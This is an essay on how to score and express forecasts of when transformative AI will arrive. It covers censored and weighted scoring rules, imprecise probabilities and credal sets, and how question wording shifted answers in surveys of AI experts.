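Scoring the CRPS in logarithms is the same as scoring it in years with each date weighted by one over the number of years since the forecast. The question "has it arrived by year 5?" then counts ten times as much as "has it arrived by year 50?". The analyst can also use other weights. Gneiting and Raftery describe a general version of the CRPS in which the analyst chooses them "to encourage the forecaster to concentrate her efforts" on the dates that matter.

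Ord's decision about writing a book depends almost entirely on the probability of arrival within five years. A government deciding on a pension reform needs good probabilities for the 2040s and 2050s. It seems reasonable to judge a forecast by how well it serves its users, and a weighted score does this directly.

The objection is that someone has to choose the weights, and that choice can determine which forecaster scores better. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated 10,000 products whose time to failure was the sum of three random stages. One simulated forecaster knew how long the first stage had taken and made ideal use of it. Another knew the first two stages but believed the last would take three times as long as it does on average. The biased forecaster did better when the score covered only the first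 six months (0.380 against 0.440), and the ideal one did better when it covered twelve (0.920 against 0.943). Both results are valid, since someone who had to act within six months would have been better off with the biased forecast.

More data wouldn't solve this problem. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinitely many outcomes, and they see no alternative to choosing the rule with the application in mind. Only a perfect forecaster ranks first under every proper rule. We have no perfect forecaster of transformative AI, so the problem affects every ranking of timelines. Leaving out weights doesn't solve it either, because scoring in plain years is also a choice of weights.

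An analyst can still prevent the worst abuse by fixing the weights before seeing the outcome, and ideally before seeing the forecasts. Someone who already knows that AI arrived after 20 years and what each expert said could pick whichever row of the table favors a preferred expert. Publishing the result under two or three sensible scales also helps and takes little effort. If the scales rank the forecasts differently, the fair conclusion is that the forecasts were about equally good.

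Scoring only the cases with certain outcomes breaks propriety. Taggart and colleagues also scored only the products that failed within four months, about a fifth of the total. The best average score then went to a forecaster who always expected failure too early, ahead of an unbiased one with the same information. Judging forecasters only on AI milestones that have already happened makes the same error and favours people who always say "soon".

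### Scoring before the event

Transformative AI may not arrive for decades, but forecasts of its arrival can be partly tested long before then. If it hasn't arrived by the scoring date, the arrival date is right-censored, meaning only a lower limit on it is known. The logarithmic score then uses the forecast's survival probability at the scoring date: score = −ln(1 − *F*(scoring date)).

Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another gives it 20%. If it hasn't arrived by then, they gave the actual outcome probabilities of 50% and 80%, so their log scores are 0.69 and 0.22, where lower is better. The outcome favours the second forecaster by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6 to 1. A listener who began with equal trust in both should now give the second about 62% of the weight and the first 38%. If it has arrived, the evidence favours the first by 2.5 to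 1 on this yes-or-no question.

The other scores also have censored versions. For the CRPS, the analyst adds up the squared gaps only as far as the scoring date. For the interval score, Taggart and colleagues replace every date after the scoring date with the scoring date, in both the forecast and the outcome. After ten years without arrival, Ord's range of 3 to 100 becomes 3 to 10 and scores 7, while the rival's range of 2 to 15 becomes 2 to 10 and scores 8. A range of 3 to 500 years would also score 7, since nothing beyond year 10 counts. The censored CRPS uses the full curves and separates the two forecasts better, at about 0.4 for Ord's and 2.4 for the rival's.

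This option isn't available to forecasters who give a mean instead of a median. Taggart and colleagues prove that no score can elicit a mean from censored outcomes, because two forecasts can give the same probabilities for every date up to the cut-off and still have different means. This matters for AI timelines because the means of wide forecasts depend heavily on the far tail. The lognormal fitted to Ord's range has a median of 17 years and a mean of 44, and with any probability on "never" the mean is infinite. The censored scores for medians and ranges still work with probability on "never", since they only use dates up to the cut-off.

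### When censored scores stay proper

*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions under which a censored score remains proper, for a broad class of rules.

The scoring date must give no information about the arrival date beyond what the forecast could already use. A date fixed in advance, such as the end of 2030, meets this condition, but a date chosen because a striking new model has just come out does not. Forecasts that assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible may also fail it. If governments slow AI down because it is nearing a dangerous threshold, the assumption no longer holds and scoring ends early, just when arrival was near, so forecasters who expected it soon never get credit.

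The other condition is that the score may reward honesty only about dates that someone could have observed. A score computed after five years can't show whether a forecaster was honest about 2090. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) reaches a harsher conclusion, that common censored versions of the logarithmic and Brier scores can become improper when observation stops early or some cases never have the event. The disagreement probably arises because Jonkers and colleagues require a score to identify the true probabilities only within the period of observation.

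Some popular scores fail even this weaker requirement. The survival-CRPS, which medical statisticians have used for patients still alive at the end of a study, applies the full CRPS if the event has happened and counts only the part up to the cut-off if it hasn't. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) shows that this isn't proper. A forecaster can improve their expected score by moving all the probability that lies after the cut-off to just after it. This doesn't change the score if the event hasn't happened, and it reduces the penalty for having expected a long wait if it has. With a cut-off at the end of 2030, a forecaster who thinks AI might take a century would do better to say that it will come in 2031 at the latest.

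Censored scores also do little to distinguish between wide forecasts. The table shows lognormals fitted to three 80% ranges, all measured from the same date, and the probability each gives to a wait of at least a given length.

| Years without arrival | 2 to 15 years | 3 to 100 years | 5 to 500 years | 3–100 favoured over 2–15 | 5–500 favoured over 3–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 82% | 90% | 1.5 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
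| 10 | 22% | 66% | 81% | 3.0 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 20 | 5% | 46% | 69% | 9.2 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

Twenty years without arrival would be fairly strong evidence against the narrow forecast, but would hardly distinguish a range that ends in 100 years from one that ends in 500. Taggart and colleagues had the same problem with far more data. When they scored late quantiles at an early cut-off, two forecasters' censored answers were identical in about 97% of cases. They needed 500,000 products to show which forecaster was better, because 10,000 weren't enough.

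Waghmare and Ziegel report a proof that, for almost any proper scoring rule and any distribution, there is another distribution with a quite different tail and nearly the same expected score. So in practice, no score can assess the last 10% of Ord's distribution, even after transformative AI arrives.

### What one event can and cannot show

A single event provides little evidence about a forecaster's calibration. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges miss one time in five, while in experiments many people's "80%" ranges contain the truth only half the time. A hit favours the calibrated forecaster over the overconfident one by just 1.6 to 1 (0.8/0.5), and a miss favours the overconfident one by 2.5 to 1 (0.5/0.2).

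Propriety doesn't help with this, because it only concerns expected scores. Suppose the lognormal fitted to 3 to 100 years describes the real chances exactly, and another forecast gives 2 to 15 years. The narrower forecast gets the better interval score whenever AI arrives within 23.4 years, which happens 59% of the time. The correct forecast is better only on average, with a score of about 234 years against 343 (lower is better), because the rare very late arrivals add so much to the narrower forecast's score. The logarithmic score favors the wrong forecast less often, but still about 40% of the time.

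Suppose that, of the two forecasters who gave 50% and 20%, the one who said 20% is right, and that both could answer many separate questions with these same probabilities. It would take about 16 questions on average for the evidence to favor the 20% forecaster by 20 to 1, but the arrival of transformative AI is only one question. Yearly updates from the same forecaster don't count as new questions, since they all concern the same event. Neither do forecasts of closely linked milestones, such as fully automated coding and superintelligence, because one wrong assumption about the pace of progress would throw off all of them. Researchers therefore look for substitutes among questions that resolve sooner, although skill at those may not carry over.

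A single outcome can still count heavily against a confident forecast. Amodei, for example, was almost certain of arrival by 2030. If that means 95%, and if his threshold is close enough to Ord's to allow a comparison, no arrival by the end of 2030 would favour Ord's one-in-five forecast by 0.80/0.05, or 16 to 1. Arrival by then would favour Amodei's by 0.95/0.20, or nearly 5 to 1. People may disagree in 2030 about whether the threshold has been crossed, so an analyst should calculate both scores and report the definition of arrival used for each.

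## Treating the range as a set of probability distributions

Every score described so far needs a distribution, or at least named quantiles, and an analyst who fits a distribution to McCarthy's "between five years and five hundred years" has to invent most of it. The analyst can instead keep every distribution consistent with what McCarthy said. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in the 1970s that a rational belief can be a set of probability distributions, which he called credal, and the statistician Peter Walley worked out much of the mathematics of this field, now called imprecise probability, in a 1991 book.

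Each event then has a lower probability, which is the smallest that any distribution in the credal set gives it, and an upper probability, which is the largest. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if transformative AI arrives by 2040. Someone who gives arrival by then a 40% probability will buy the ticket below $40 and sell it above $40. Someone whose credal set runs from 20% to 60% will buy below $20, sell above $60, and do neither at prices in between.

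Prices can be a misleading guide to what somebody believes, though. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, consider a bookmaker who suspects that the customer already knows the answer. The bookmaker's only safe course is to buy at $0 and sell at $100, and an observer learns nothing about the bookmaker's beliefs from those prices. Someone forecasting AI who trades with employees of the leading labs might quote similar prices while privately holding a much narrower range.

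### The box for "5 to 500 years"

A probability box gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of arrival by each date. If McCarthy's range is a central 90% interval, human-level AI has a 5% chance of arriving by year 5 and a 95% chance of arriving by year 500. Because the probability of arrival can only rise with time, the range implies only that the probability by year 54, the end of 2026, is between 5% and 95%. The set of distributions consistent with the range includes one with 90% of its probability in the 1980s and another with 90% in the 2460s.

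| Reading of "5 to 500 years" | Arrival by year 5 | Arrival by year 54 | Arrival by year 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central 99% interval | 0.5% | 0.5–99.5% | 99.5% |
| Central 90% interval | 5% | 5–95% | 95% |
| Central 66% interval | 17% | 17–83% | 83% |
| At least 66% inside, tails unspecified | 0–34% | 0–100% | 66–100% |

The last row follows the IPCC's definition of "likely", and it sets no limit on the probability of arrival by 2026. The whole 66% could fall before year 54 or after it, and the remainder could fall on either side of the range. Even if McCarthy had been certain that the date lay inside his range, the box at year 54 would still run from 0% to 100%.

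In the other rows, oddly, the box for 2026 gets narrower the less sure McCarthy was of the range. A central 66% interval puts 17% on arrival by year 5, so the probability of arrival by year 54 must be at least 17%. The limits come entirely from claims about the tails, and McCarthy made none.

Extra quantiles narrow the possible probabilities a great deal. Ord's 80% interval alone leaves the chance of transformative AI by 2050 anywhere between 10% and 90%. His median of 2038 raises the lower limit to 50%. His median and his one in five chance of arrival within five years together put the chance by 2035 between 20% and 50%.

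An analyst can also exclude distributions that nobody would believe, such as those that put nearly all their probability on a single year. If the analyst caps the hazard at 2% a year, slightly above the peak of the lognormal curve fitted to the same range at 90% coverage, the upper limit for 2026 drops from 95% to 64%. With a cap of 5% a year, it drops only to 92%. Like the lognormal, the cap is the analyst's assumption, but it is weaker and easier to argue about.

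Without some such assumption, evidence does little to sharpen the forecast. The standard way to update a credal set, Walley's generalised Bayes rule, is to update each distribution in it separately. Under the central 90% reading, arrival by year 500 has a probability of exactly 95%. Suppose 54 years pass without human-level AI. A distribution that had put 95% of its probability before year 54 has only the last 5% left, all of it after year 500 and so at least 446 years away. One that had put almost nothing before year 54 barely changes. The forecast is therefore vaguer than it was at the start, because the probability of arrival by year 500 can now be anything from 0% to about 95%, and so can the probability of arrival in the next year.

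### Asking experts for a range of probabilities

These limits are wide because an analyst derived them from two numbers. Experts can also state lower and upper probabilities themselves, as climate scientists did in a study that Elmar Kriegler and colleagues published in 2009. They asked about five possible "tipping points":

- a major change in the Atlantic's overturning circulation
- the melting of the Greenland ice sheet
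- the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet
- the dieback of the Amazon rainforest
- a shift in the El Niño cycle

The experts gave a probability interval for each event under low, medium and high warming. They could give a narrow interval if they had a firm view and a very wide one if they had no view.

The 43 scientists often gave wide intervals. Without reducing these to a best guess, the researchers calculated a conservative lower limit for the probability of triggering at least one of the five events. It was 16% if the world warmed by 2 to 4°C above its temperature in 2000, and 56% if it warmed by more than 4°C. A government can act on a lower limit of 16% without knowing whether the true probability is 20% or 70%.

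The lower limit on the chance that at least one of several events happens depends on how closely the events are linked. If experts give each of five events a probability of at least 5%, and the events are independent, the chance of at least one is at least about 23%. If the events might all happen together or not at all, the lower limit stays at 5%. AI milestones are closely linked, so they are probably nearer to the second case.

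AI experts could likewise be asked for the lowest and highest probabilities of arrival by 2040 that they could defend. The answer might not be useful, because someone in McCarthy's position might well say 0% and 100%. But it would at least be the expert's own, and an expert who said "5% to 50%" would have ruled out probabilities below 5% and above 50%.

### Confidence levels as nested sets

Credal sets also offer a way to make sense of the IPCC's two scales, confidence and likelihood. In the Fifth Assessment Report, assessors expressed high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C, but only medium confidence that it was very unlikely to be above 6°C. Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill noticed a tension between these findings. If at least 66% of the probability lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, at most 34% is left for values above 6°C. That consequence seems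 to deserve high confidence, yet the assessors gave their own statement about values above 6°C only medium confidence.

They attach confidence to a probability statement instead of a range of temperatures. Each confidence level gets its own credal set, and the sets for higher confidence contain those for lower confidence. Assessors can then say with medium confidence that the chance of exceeding 6°C is at most 10%, and with high confidence that it is at most about a third, without the two statements conflicting. They can also raise their confidence without new research by making a weaker claim.

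McCarthy's range fits this pattern. An analyst might put the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026 at 5% to 95%, then at 5% to 64% with less confidence, assuming the 2% cap on the hazard, and finally at 52% with even less confidence, assuming the lognormal. Each answer lies inside the one before, so the order of confidence is clear, but the level of confidence at each step is a matter of judgement. Even the widest range doesn't justify "high confidence" if the 90% coverage was itself a guess.

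The proposal would also give meaning to a verdict such as "80% probability, low confidence" on Ord's forecast. The 80% would belong to a small inner set, and a larger set, held with more confidence, might allow anything from 50% to 95%. Hill has developed a decision rule in which people use a larger set when the stakes are higher. Ord could then plan a book around his one in five chance of arrival within five years, while a government deciding whether to regulate would have to consider a wider range of probabilities.

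### Why no ordinary score rewards an honest set

Brier's way of scoring single probabilities, in which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe, does not carry over to credal sets. A small example suggests why. Suppose a forecaster reports a 20% to 80% chance of arrival by 2040, and the scoring rule treats arrival and non-arrival alike. The report is symmetric, so its penalty is the same in both cases. A plain 50% also gets the same Brier penalty either way, 0.25.

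A forecast of 50% is penalized 0.25 whatever happens. If the range's penalty is above 0.25, a forecaster is certain to do better by saying 50%, so nobody should report the range. If it is below 0.25, the range is certain to beat 50%, so even someone forecasting a fair coin should report "20% to 80%" for heads. If it is exactly 0.25, the forecaster gains nothing by reporting the range instead of 50%.

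Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved a general version of this in 2012. They showed that no strictly proper score for sets of probability distributions exists if the score is a single number that changes smoothly with the report.

James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, argued in 1998 that closeness to the truth is what makes credences, or degrees of belief, rational. In 2010 he argued that credences should be sets of probability distributions. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the theorem to show that he can't keep both claims as they stand. Joyce would give up the requirement that accuracy be a single number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would instead let rational people regard some other belief as no less accurate than their own.

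Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, goes further and argues that, on plausible assumptions about accuracy, anyone who cares only about accuracy must reject the idea that vague evidence *requires* imprecise credences, and that even permitting them causes problems. This is a serious problem for people who justify all their rules of belief by accuracy, but less so for people who value credal sets for other reasons, such as showing readers how little the evidence settles.

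### A proof that the score must be constant

*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives a short proof of a stronger result. In the paper, higher scores are better, and a score is proper if forecasters' expected score from reporting their own set is at least as high as from reporting any other, under *every* distribution in their own set. The proof uses the report "no idea", meaning the set of all possible distributions.

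1. A forecaster with no idea holds every distribution, including those that are certain of one outcome. For honesty to pay under all of them, "no idea" must score at least as well as any other report, whatever happens.
2. A forecaster who believes a single distribution must expect to do at least as well by reporting it as by saying "no idea". By step 1 the forecaster can't expect to do better, so the two expected scores are equal.
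3. The same holds for a forecaster with any set in between. Under each distribution in the set, the honest report and "no idea" have equal expected scores.
4. "No idea" never does worse on any outcome, and its average is the same. The two reports must therefore get the same score on every outcome that the forecaster thought possible.

So a careful forecaster who says 70% gets the same score as one who has no idea. Singh and colleagues conclude that a proper score must be constant across all forecasts. That is slightly too strong, because a score can still penalize a forecast that ruled out the actual outcome, and under their own definition of a regular score that penalty is infinite. If McCarthy had been certain that the date would fall within 5 to 500 years, he could have lost points if it fell in year 3. If he had allowed any chance of that, he would have scored the same as someone who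 had no idea.

### Ways around the theorems

Singh and colleagues attribute the failure to indecision. A forecaster whose range is 20% to 60% can't rank two reports when one looks better at 20% and the other at 60%. The person using the forecast can resolve this by announcing in advance how they will combine the probabilities, perhaps by averaging them or assuming the worst, and by paying the forecaster a share of the gains from the resulting decision.

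Announcing a rule isn't enough, because the forecaster can game it. If the user always takes the midpoint, a forecaster who holds 20% to 60% can report 40%. So the user announces a lottery over rules and makes the draw only after the forecast is in. Suppose the draw picks a point uniformly at random from the reported range, and the user acts on the probability at that point. A forecaster who holds 20% to 60% wants the user to act on 20% when the draw picks the bottom end and on 60% when it picks the top end. Only reporting the honest range gives the forecaster the preferred probability for every draw. If the payment follows the Brier score, reporting 40% instead lowers it by about 0.013 on average.

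The method works only if every probability leads to a different best decision, since otherwise forecasters could misreport some ranges without losing anything. It also assumes that forecasters will accept the user's lottery as the way to choose which of their own probabilities counts, and someone who believes that nothing in the evidence favours 20% over 60% may see no reason to. Finally, it needs an agreement before the forecast and a payment after the event, which for transformative AI could be decades away.

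Schervish and colleagues drop the idea of scoring the set. They ask which single probabilities the expert would be willing to submit under an ordinary proper score. The answer depends on the rule by which the expert decides what is acceptable:

| The expert's rule | Holds only 10% and 90% | Holds everything from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Levi's rule: submit any number that is best under some distribution in the set | 10% or 90% | Anything from 10% to 30% |
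| Maximality: submit any number that no other beats under every distribution | Anything from 10% to 90% | Anything from 10% to 30% |
| Worst case: submit the number with the best guaranteed expected score (Brier) | 50% | 30% |

Only Levi's rule recovers the exact set, including sets with a gap in the middle. That could matter for McCarthy, whose two accounts of the problem may have amounted to one early distribution and one late one, with nothing in between. Under the worst-case rule, an expert whose range is 5% to 95% and one whose range is 45% to 55% both submit 50%. The submitted number also depends on the scoring rule. Under another strictly proper scoring rule that Schervish and colleagues construct, the first expert would submit 58% and the second 55%, the closest value in the second expert's range.

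### Scoring a set by the decisions it leads to

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) argue in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* that nobody can evaluate a set of probabilities "in the void". Their score requires a particular decision and a long run of cases. The user picks the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss across the forecaster's set. The forecaster's score is that action's worst-case expected loss across the probabilities that actually generate the cases.

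For example, a government could spend 10 on preparing for transformative AI, or do nothing and lose 100 if it arrives by 2040. With a forecast of 5% to 95%, doing nothing has a worst-case expected loss of 95, so the government prepares. A forecast of exactly 95% leads to the same choice and therefore gets the same score as the range.

Suppose the government must also decide whether to build a large railway. If it builds and AI arrives by 2040, it wastes 50. If it doesn't build and AI doesn't arrive by then, it loses 100 in benefits. With the range, the worst expected loss is 47.5 from building and 95 from not building, so the government builds. With the forecast of exactly 95%, it doesn't build. If the real probabilities vary between 5% and 95%, the range scores 47.5 and the single number scores 95.

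Fröhlich and Williamson prove both parts of this in general. Reporting the true set never does worse than any other report. For any fixed decision, there are cases in which a single distribution does equally well, but for any competing report, there is some decision for which the true set does better. Reporting a set is therefore most useful to forecasters who don't know how their audience will use the forecast, as is usually true of people who publish AI timelines.

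One notion of calibration for sets of probabilities comes from insurance. It treats the forecaster as insuring users against the losses from following the forecast, at a price equal to the highest expected loss under any distribution in the forecaster's set. A calibrated forecaster breaks even in the long run under the worst of the real probabilities. The best-scoring forecast is calibrated when forecasts are single probabilities, but it need not be when they are sets, and a set that leads to the best decisions may still understate the losses to come.

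This result comes from an experiment in which models predicted whether a person had a job, using US survey data with each of the 50 states as a separate source. One method fitted a model to each state and reported all 50 predictions as a set. Others trained a model to give a single probability that would do well in the worst state for one particular decision. On new data, worst-state losses were 5% to 21% higher with the set than with the model trained for the decision at hand. But the set almost never led to an underestimate of the losses, whereas the single-probability models sometimes led to estimates that were far too low.

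Nobody can run this test on a single event such as the arrival of transformative AI, but the experiment suggests what a user gains and loses by asking for a wide set of probabilities.

### Trading precision against accuracy

A score can also explicitly reward width. *Evaluating imprecise forecasts* (Konek 2023) judges a set of probability distributions by the bets it recommends. Konek's scores average two kinds of error, recommending bad bets and failing to recommend good ones. A wide set recommends few bets, so it makes few errors of the first kind but many of the second.

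The difficulty is choosing the weights. A much simpler score, a weighted average of the Brier penalties for the best and worst probabilities in a range, has the same problem. For "20% to 80%", the best penalty is 0.04 and the worst is 0.64, whether or not the event happens. If the two get equal weight, the range scores 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 for a plain 50%. If the best penalty gets 80% of the weight, the range scores 0.16, which is better. With that weight, 20% to 80% is the best of all ranges centred on 50%, whether the forecast is about a fair coin or the arrival of AI. Whoever sets the weight therefore decides how vague a forecaster should be. Such a score might still help to compare forecasters who all accept the same weight, but it can't settle whether Ord's range is too wide.

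### Should a forecaster have one number?

These difficulties add to an older dispute about whether rational people should have imprecise credences at all. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in 2010 that they should not. His argument uses two bets on the same hypothesis, which could be that transformative AI will arrive by 2040. Bet A wins $15 if the hypothesis is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet B loses $10 if the hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false. Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5.

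Bet A is worth taking if the probability is above 40%, and bet B if it is below 60%, so someone with a single probability will always take at least one. Someone with a credal set of 5% to 95% may refuse both, A because it looks bad at 5% and B because it looks bad at 95%. Taking both bets guarantees $5. Elga thinks it is plainly irrational to turn that down, even though the bets come one after the other, since the person knows in advance that both will be offered.

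One reply is that the person should treat the bets as a package and never refuse both, because refusing both is worse than taking both under every distribution in the set. The choice about B then depends on whether the person has already refused A, and Elga asks why it should, since that refusal changed nothing about the hypothesis or the money at stake. The philosopher Sarah Moss defends refusing both by comparing it to a change of mind, which can leave a person worse off without being irrational. A forecaster could also always bet according to one distribution from the set, such as the middle one, but would then bet exactly like someone with a single probability.

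Joyce's defence concerns what the evidence can justify. If someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and treats every bias as equally likely, then every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, is equally likely too. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, very slightly higher than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce doubts that ignorance could justify such a specific comparison. Similarly, the lognormal's 52% implies that in 1972 McCarthy should have preferred a bet on human-level AI by the end of 2026 to a bet on a fair coin toss, and nothing in his notes supports that preference.

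Before her paper on accuracy, Schoenfield (2012) defended imprecise credences on different grounds in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*. She distinguished what the evidence supports from what a person ought to believe, which depends partly on the person's mental abilities. Perhaps the evidence about AI supports one exact probability, but no human could work out which. That would make it reasonable to hold a set of probabilities, and would explain why a better forecaster might hold a narrower set.

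### Lewis's advice: give the number and say how far it would move

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2020) thinks forecasters should report precise probabilities even though they are often very unsure of them. If someone's best guess is a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year, rounding it to "10%" or "pretty unlikely" loses information, and anyone who multiplies the 10% by other estimates carries forward an error of a sixth. Lewis would say "12%, but if I spent another five hours on this I'd expect to move by 6 points", and he calls the second part the resilience of the estimate.

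Lewis's evidence comes from forecasting research. Everyone's Brier scores got worse when researchers rounded their forecasts into seven bins, although for typical forecasters the loss was only about 1%. Rounding to the nearest 10% significantly hurt the best forecasters and had no detectable effect on the rest. Lewis thinks the effect on the rest is real but too small to detect. This is an argument against rounding, but it doesn't quite answer Joyce, who denies that there is an exact number to round.

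One reader of the post asked whether the extra wording would be too clumsy for public reports, and Lewis replied that it is worth the trouble for important numbers. Another reader pointed out that resilience could mean how much an estimate might move after an hour's thought, after the forecaster hears a top forecaster's view, or after five more years of evidence. These amounts could differ a great deal.

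For AI timelines the last meaning is probably the most useful, and an analyst can check it before the arrival date is known. If Lifland had written in 2021 that his median of 2060 might move by 30 years within four years, his later forecasts would have been consistent with that, since his median had reached 2032 by the end of 2024. A claim that it would move by no more than five years would have been wrong. An analyst can't check a credal set this way unless the forecaster also says how it should shrink.

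Lewis's method needs someone to supply the number, and McCarthy didn't. An analyst who won't invent one is left with the box, which puts the probability of arrival by the end of 2026 between 5% and 95%, or between 0% and 100% if the equal tails are also in doubt.

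## What surveys of AI experts show about how to ask

In surveys, thousands of AI experts have given the probabilities that McCarthy left out. Their answers depend a great deal on how the question is worded.

The longest-running survey of AI researchers began in 2016 with 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the questions they answered. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has led every round. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round, about 15% of those contacted. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its *FAQ* on the method, posted in October 2025, still listed the results as "coming soon".

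The 2023 answers are out of date as forecasts. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, researchers in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The 2023 survey is still very good evidence about how wording affects answers, because the team randomly assigned respondents different versions of the same question.

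### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Half of the 2023 respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the "fixed-probabilities" format). The other half estimated the chance of reaching the milestone within 10, 20 and 50 years (the "fixed-years" format). Someone with a settled forecast would give answers that fit the same probability curve in either format.

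The two halves gave very different forecasts for milestones such as "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fixed-probabilities group put the 50% date 17 years away, and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. The conflict is clearest in the raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulated. The median respondent asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 20 years, while the median respondent asked for the chance within 20 years said 30%.

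The same thing happened with single occupations. When respondents were asked how likely machines were to be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. But about 85% of those asked instead for the year when that chance would reach 50% named 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues found this pattern in all three published rounds. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. Recent events slightly favour the format that produces earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months and found that AI experts had expected it to be slower, though this is weak evidence about a date in the 2040s or later.

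Part of the difference may come from people who think the milestone might never arrive. They can easily give a low probability for every year on a list, but someone who gives "never" a 20% chance can't name a year by which the milestone is 90% likely. Some wrote "never" or "infinity", and the team entered these answers as 100 million years. As a result, the mean answer for when full automation of labour would be 50% likely was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers before averaging, so their results hardly depend on the number they chose for "never".

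### All tasks and all occupations

A second change of wording made an even bigger difference. Some respondents forecast when machines would outperform people at every *task*, while others forecast when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The two sets of dates should have been close, since an occupation is roughly a set of tasks.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
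|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, but they list several differences between the two sets of questions. The tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupations question did not. Some people may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions asked only about feasibility.

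The order of the questions could matter too. Before the question about all occupations, respondents forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, so many of these AI researchers had just been thinking about how hard people like themselves would be to replace. 80,000 Hours notes that the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043. It also suggests a simpler explanation, that respondents may not have thought very carefully.

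These wording effects are larger than the differences the team measured between groups of respondents. Respondents who did their undergraduate studies in Asia expected machines to outperform people at all tasks 11 years earlier than everyone else did. Changing the question format moved the expected date by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69.

### Why wording matters more when ranges are wide

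A wide forecast puts little probability on any one year, so a small change in probability corresponds to a large change in years. Suppose a new wording lowers a forecaster's probability of arrival by their median date from 50% to 30%, which is the size of the gap between the two formats' answers at 20 years. The table shows how this changes lognormal forecasts of different widths.

| 80% range | Median before | Median after |
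|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 5 to 50 years | 16 years | 25 years |
| 3 to 100 years | 17 years | 35 years |
| 5 to 500 years | 50 years | 128 years |

The shift in probability is the same in every row. It moves the median by two years for the narrowest range and by 78 years for McCarthy's, if his is read as an 80% range.

This makes the 69-year gap less puzzling. The combined forecast gave all tasks a 50% chance of being automatable by 2047 and all occupations a little under 20%, a difference of about 30 percentage points. But the forecast for all tasks takes 63 years to rise from 50% to 80%, so wording that lowered it by 30 points would delay the median by more than half a century.

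People with very wide ranges may also be easier to influence. Unlike someone who is fairly sure of 10 to 20 years, someone who would say "5 to 500 years" probably has no date in mind before reading the question and has to build an answer from whatever it mentions, such as a list of years or a list of jobs. The survey can't separate this from the effect of thinly spread probability. One reader compared the two formats on ten of the survey's narrower milestones over ten years and found that the answers differed in no consistent direction, which is roughly what one would expect if the problem is worst at long range.

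### From three answers to one curve

Before combining answers given in two formats, Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's three answers, choosing the two parameters that minimize the squared gaps between the curve and the answers. They first discard sets of answers in which the probability falls over time, which 196 people gave.

In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answers about all tasks were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. A gamma curve with a median of 20 years fits these answers well, giving 10% by year 5 and 88% by year 50. Gamma curves fit less well for people whose forecasts have longer tails.

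The team then averages the fitted probabilities at each date, weighting the two formats equally. This turned 17 years and 34 years into a single date of 2047, 24 years after the survey.

Adamczewski goes further and merges the answers about tasks and occupations because the two questions concern nearly the same event. He takes medians instead of averages and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also has a practical reason for merging, because six of the seven later papers that quoted a date from the survey quoted only the one for tasks, so readers mostly saw 2047. The objection is that 2073 lies between the answers to the two questions and answers neither, but a reader who sees only 2047 is arguably worse off.

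### The expert panel of spring 2026

The most recent large effort is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers and superforecasters (people who did unusually well in past forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of its April and May 2026 round.

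The panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 performance. It must also cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same article gives a harder target, which is to beat *top* human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

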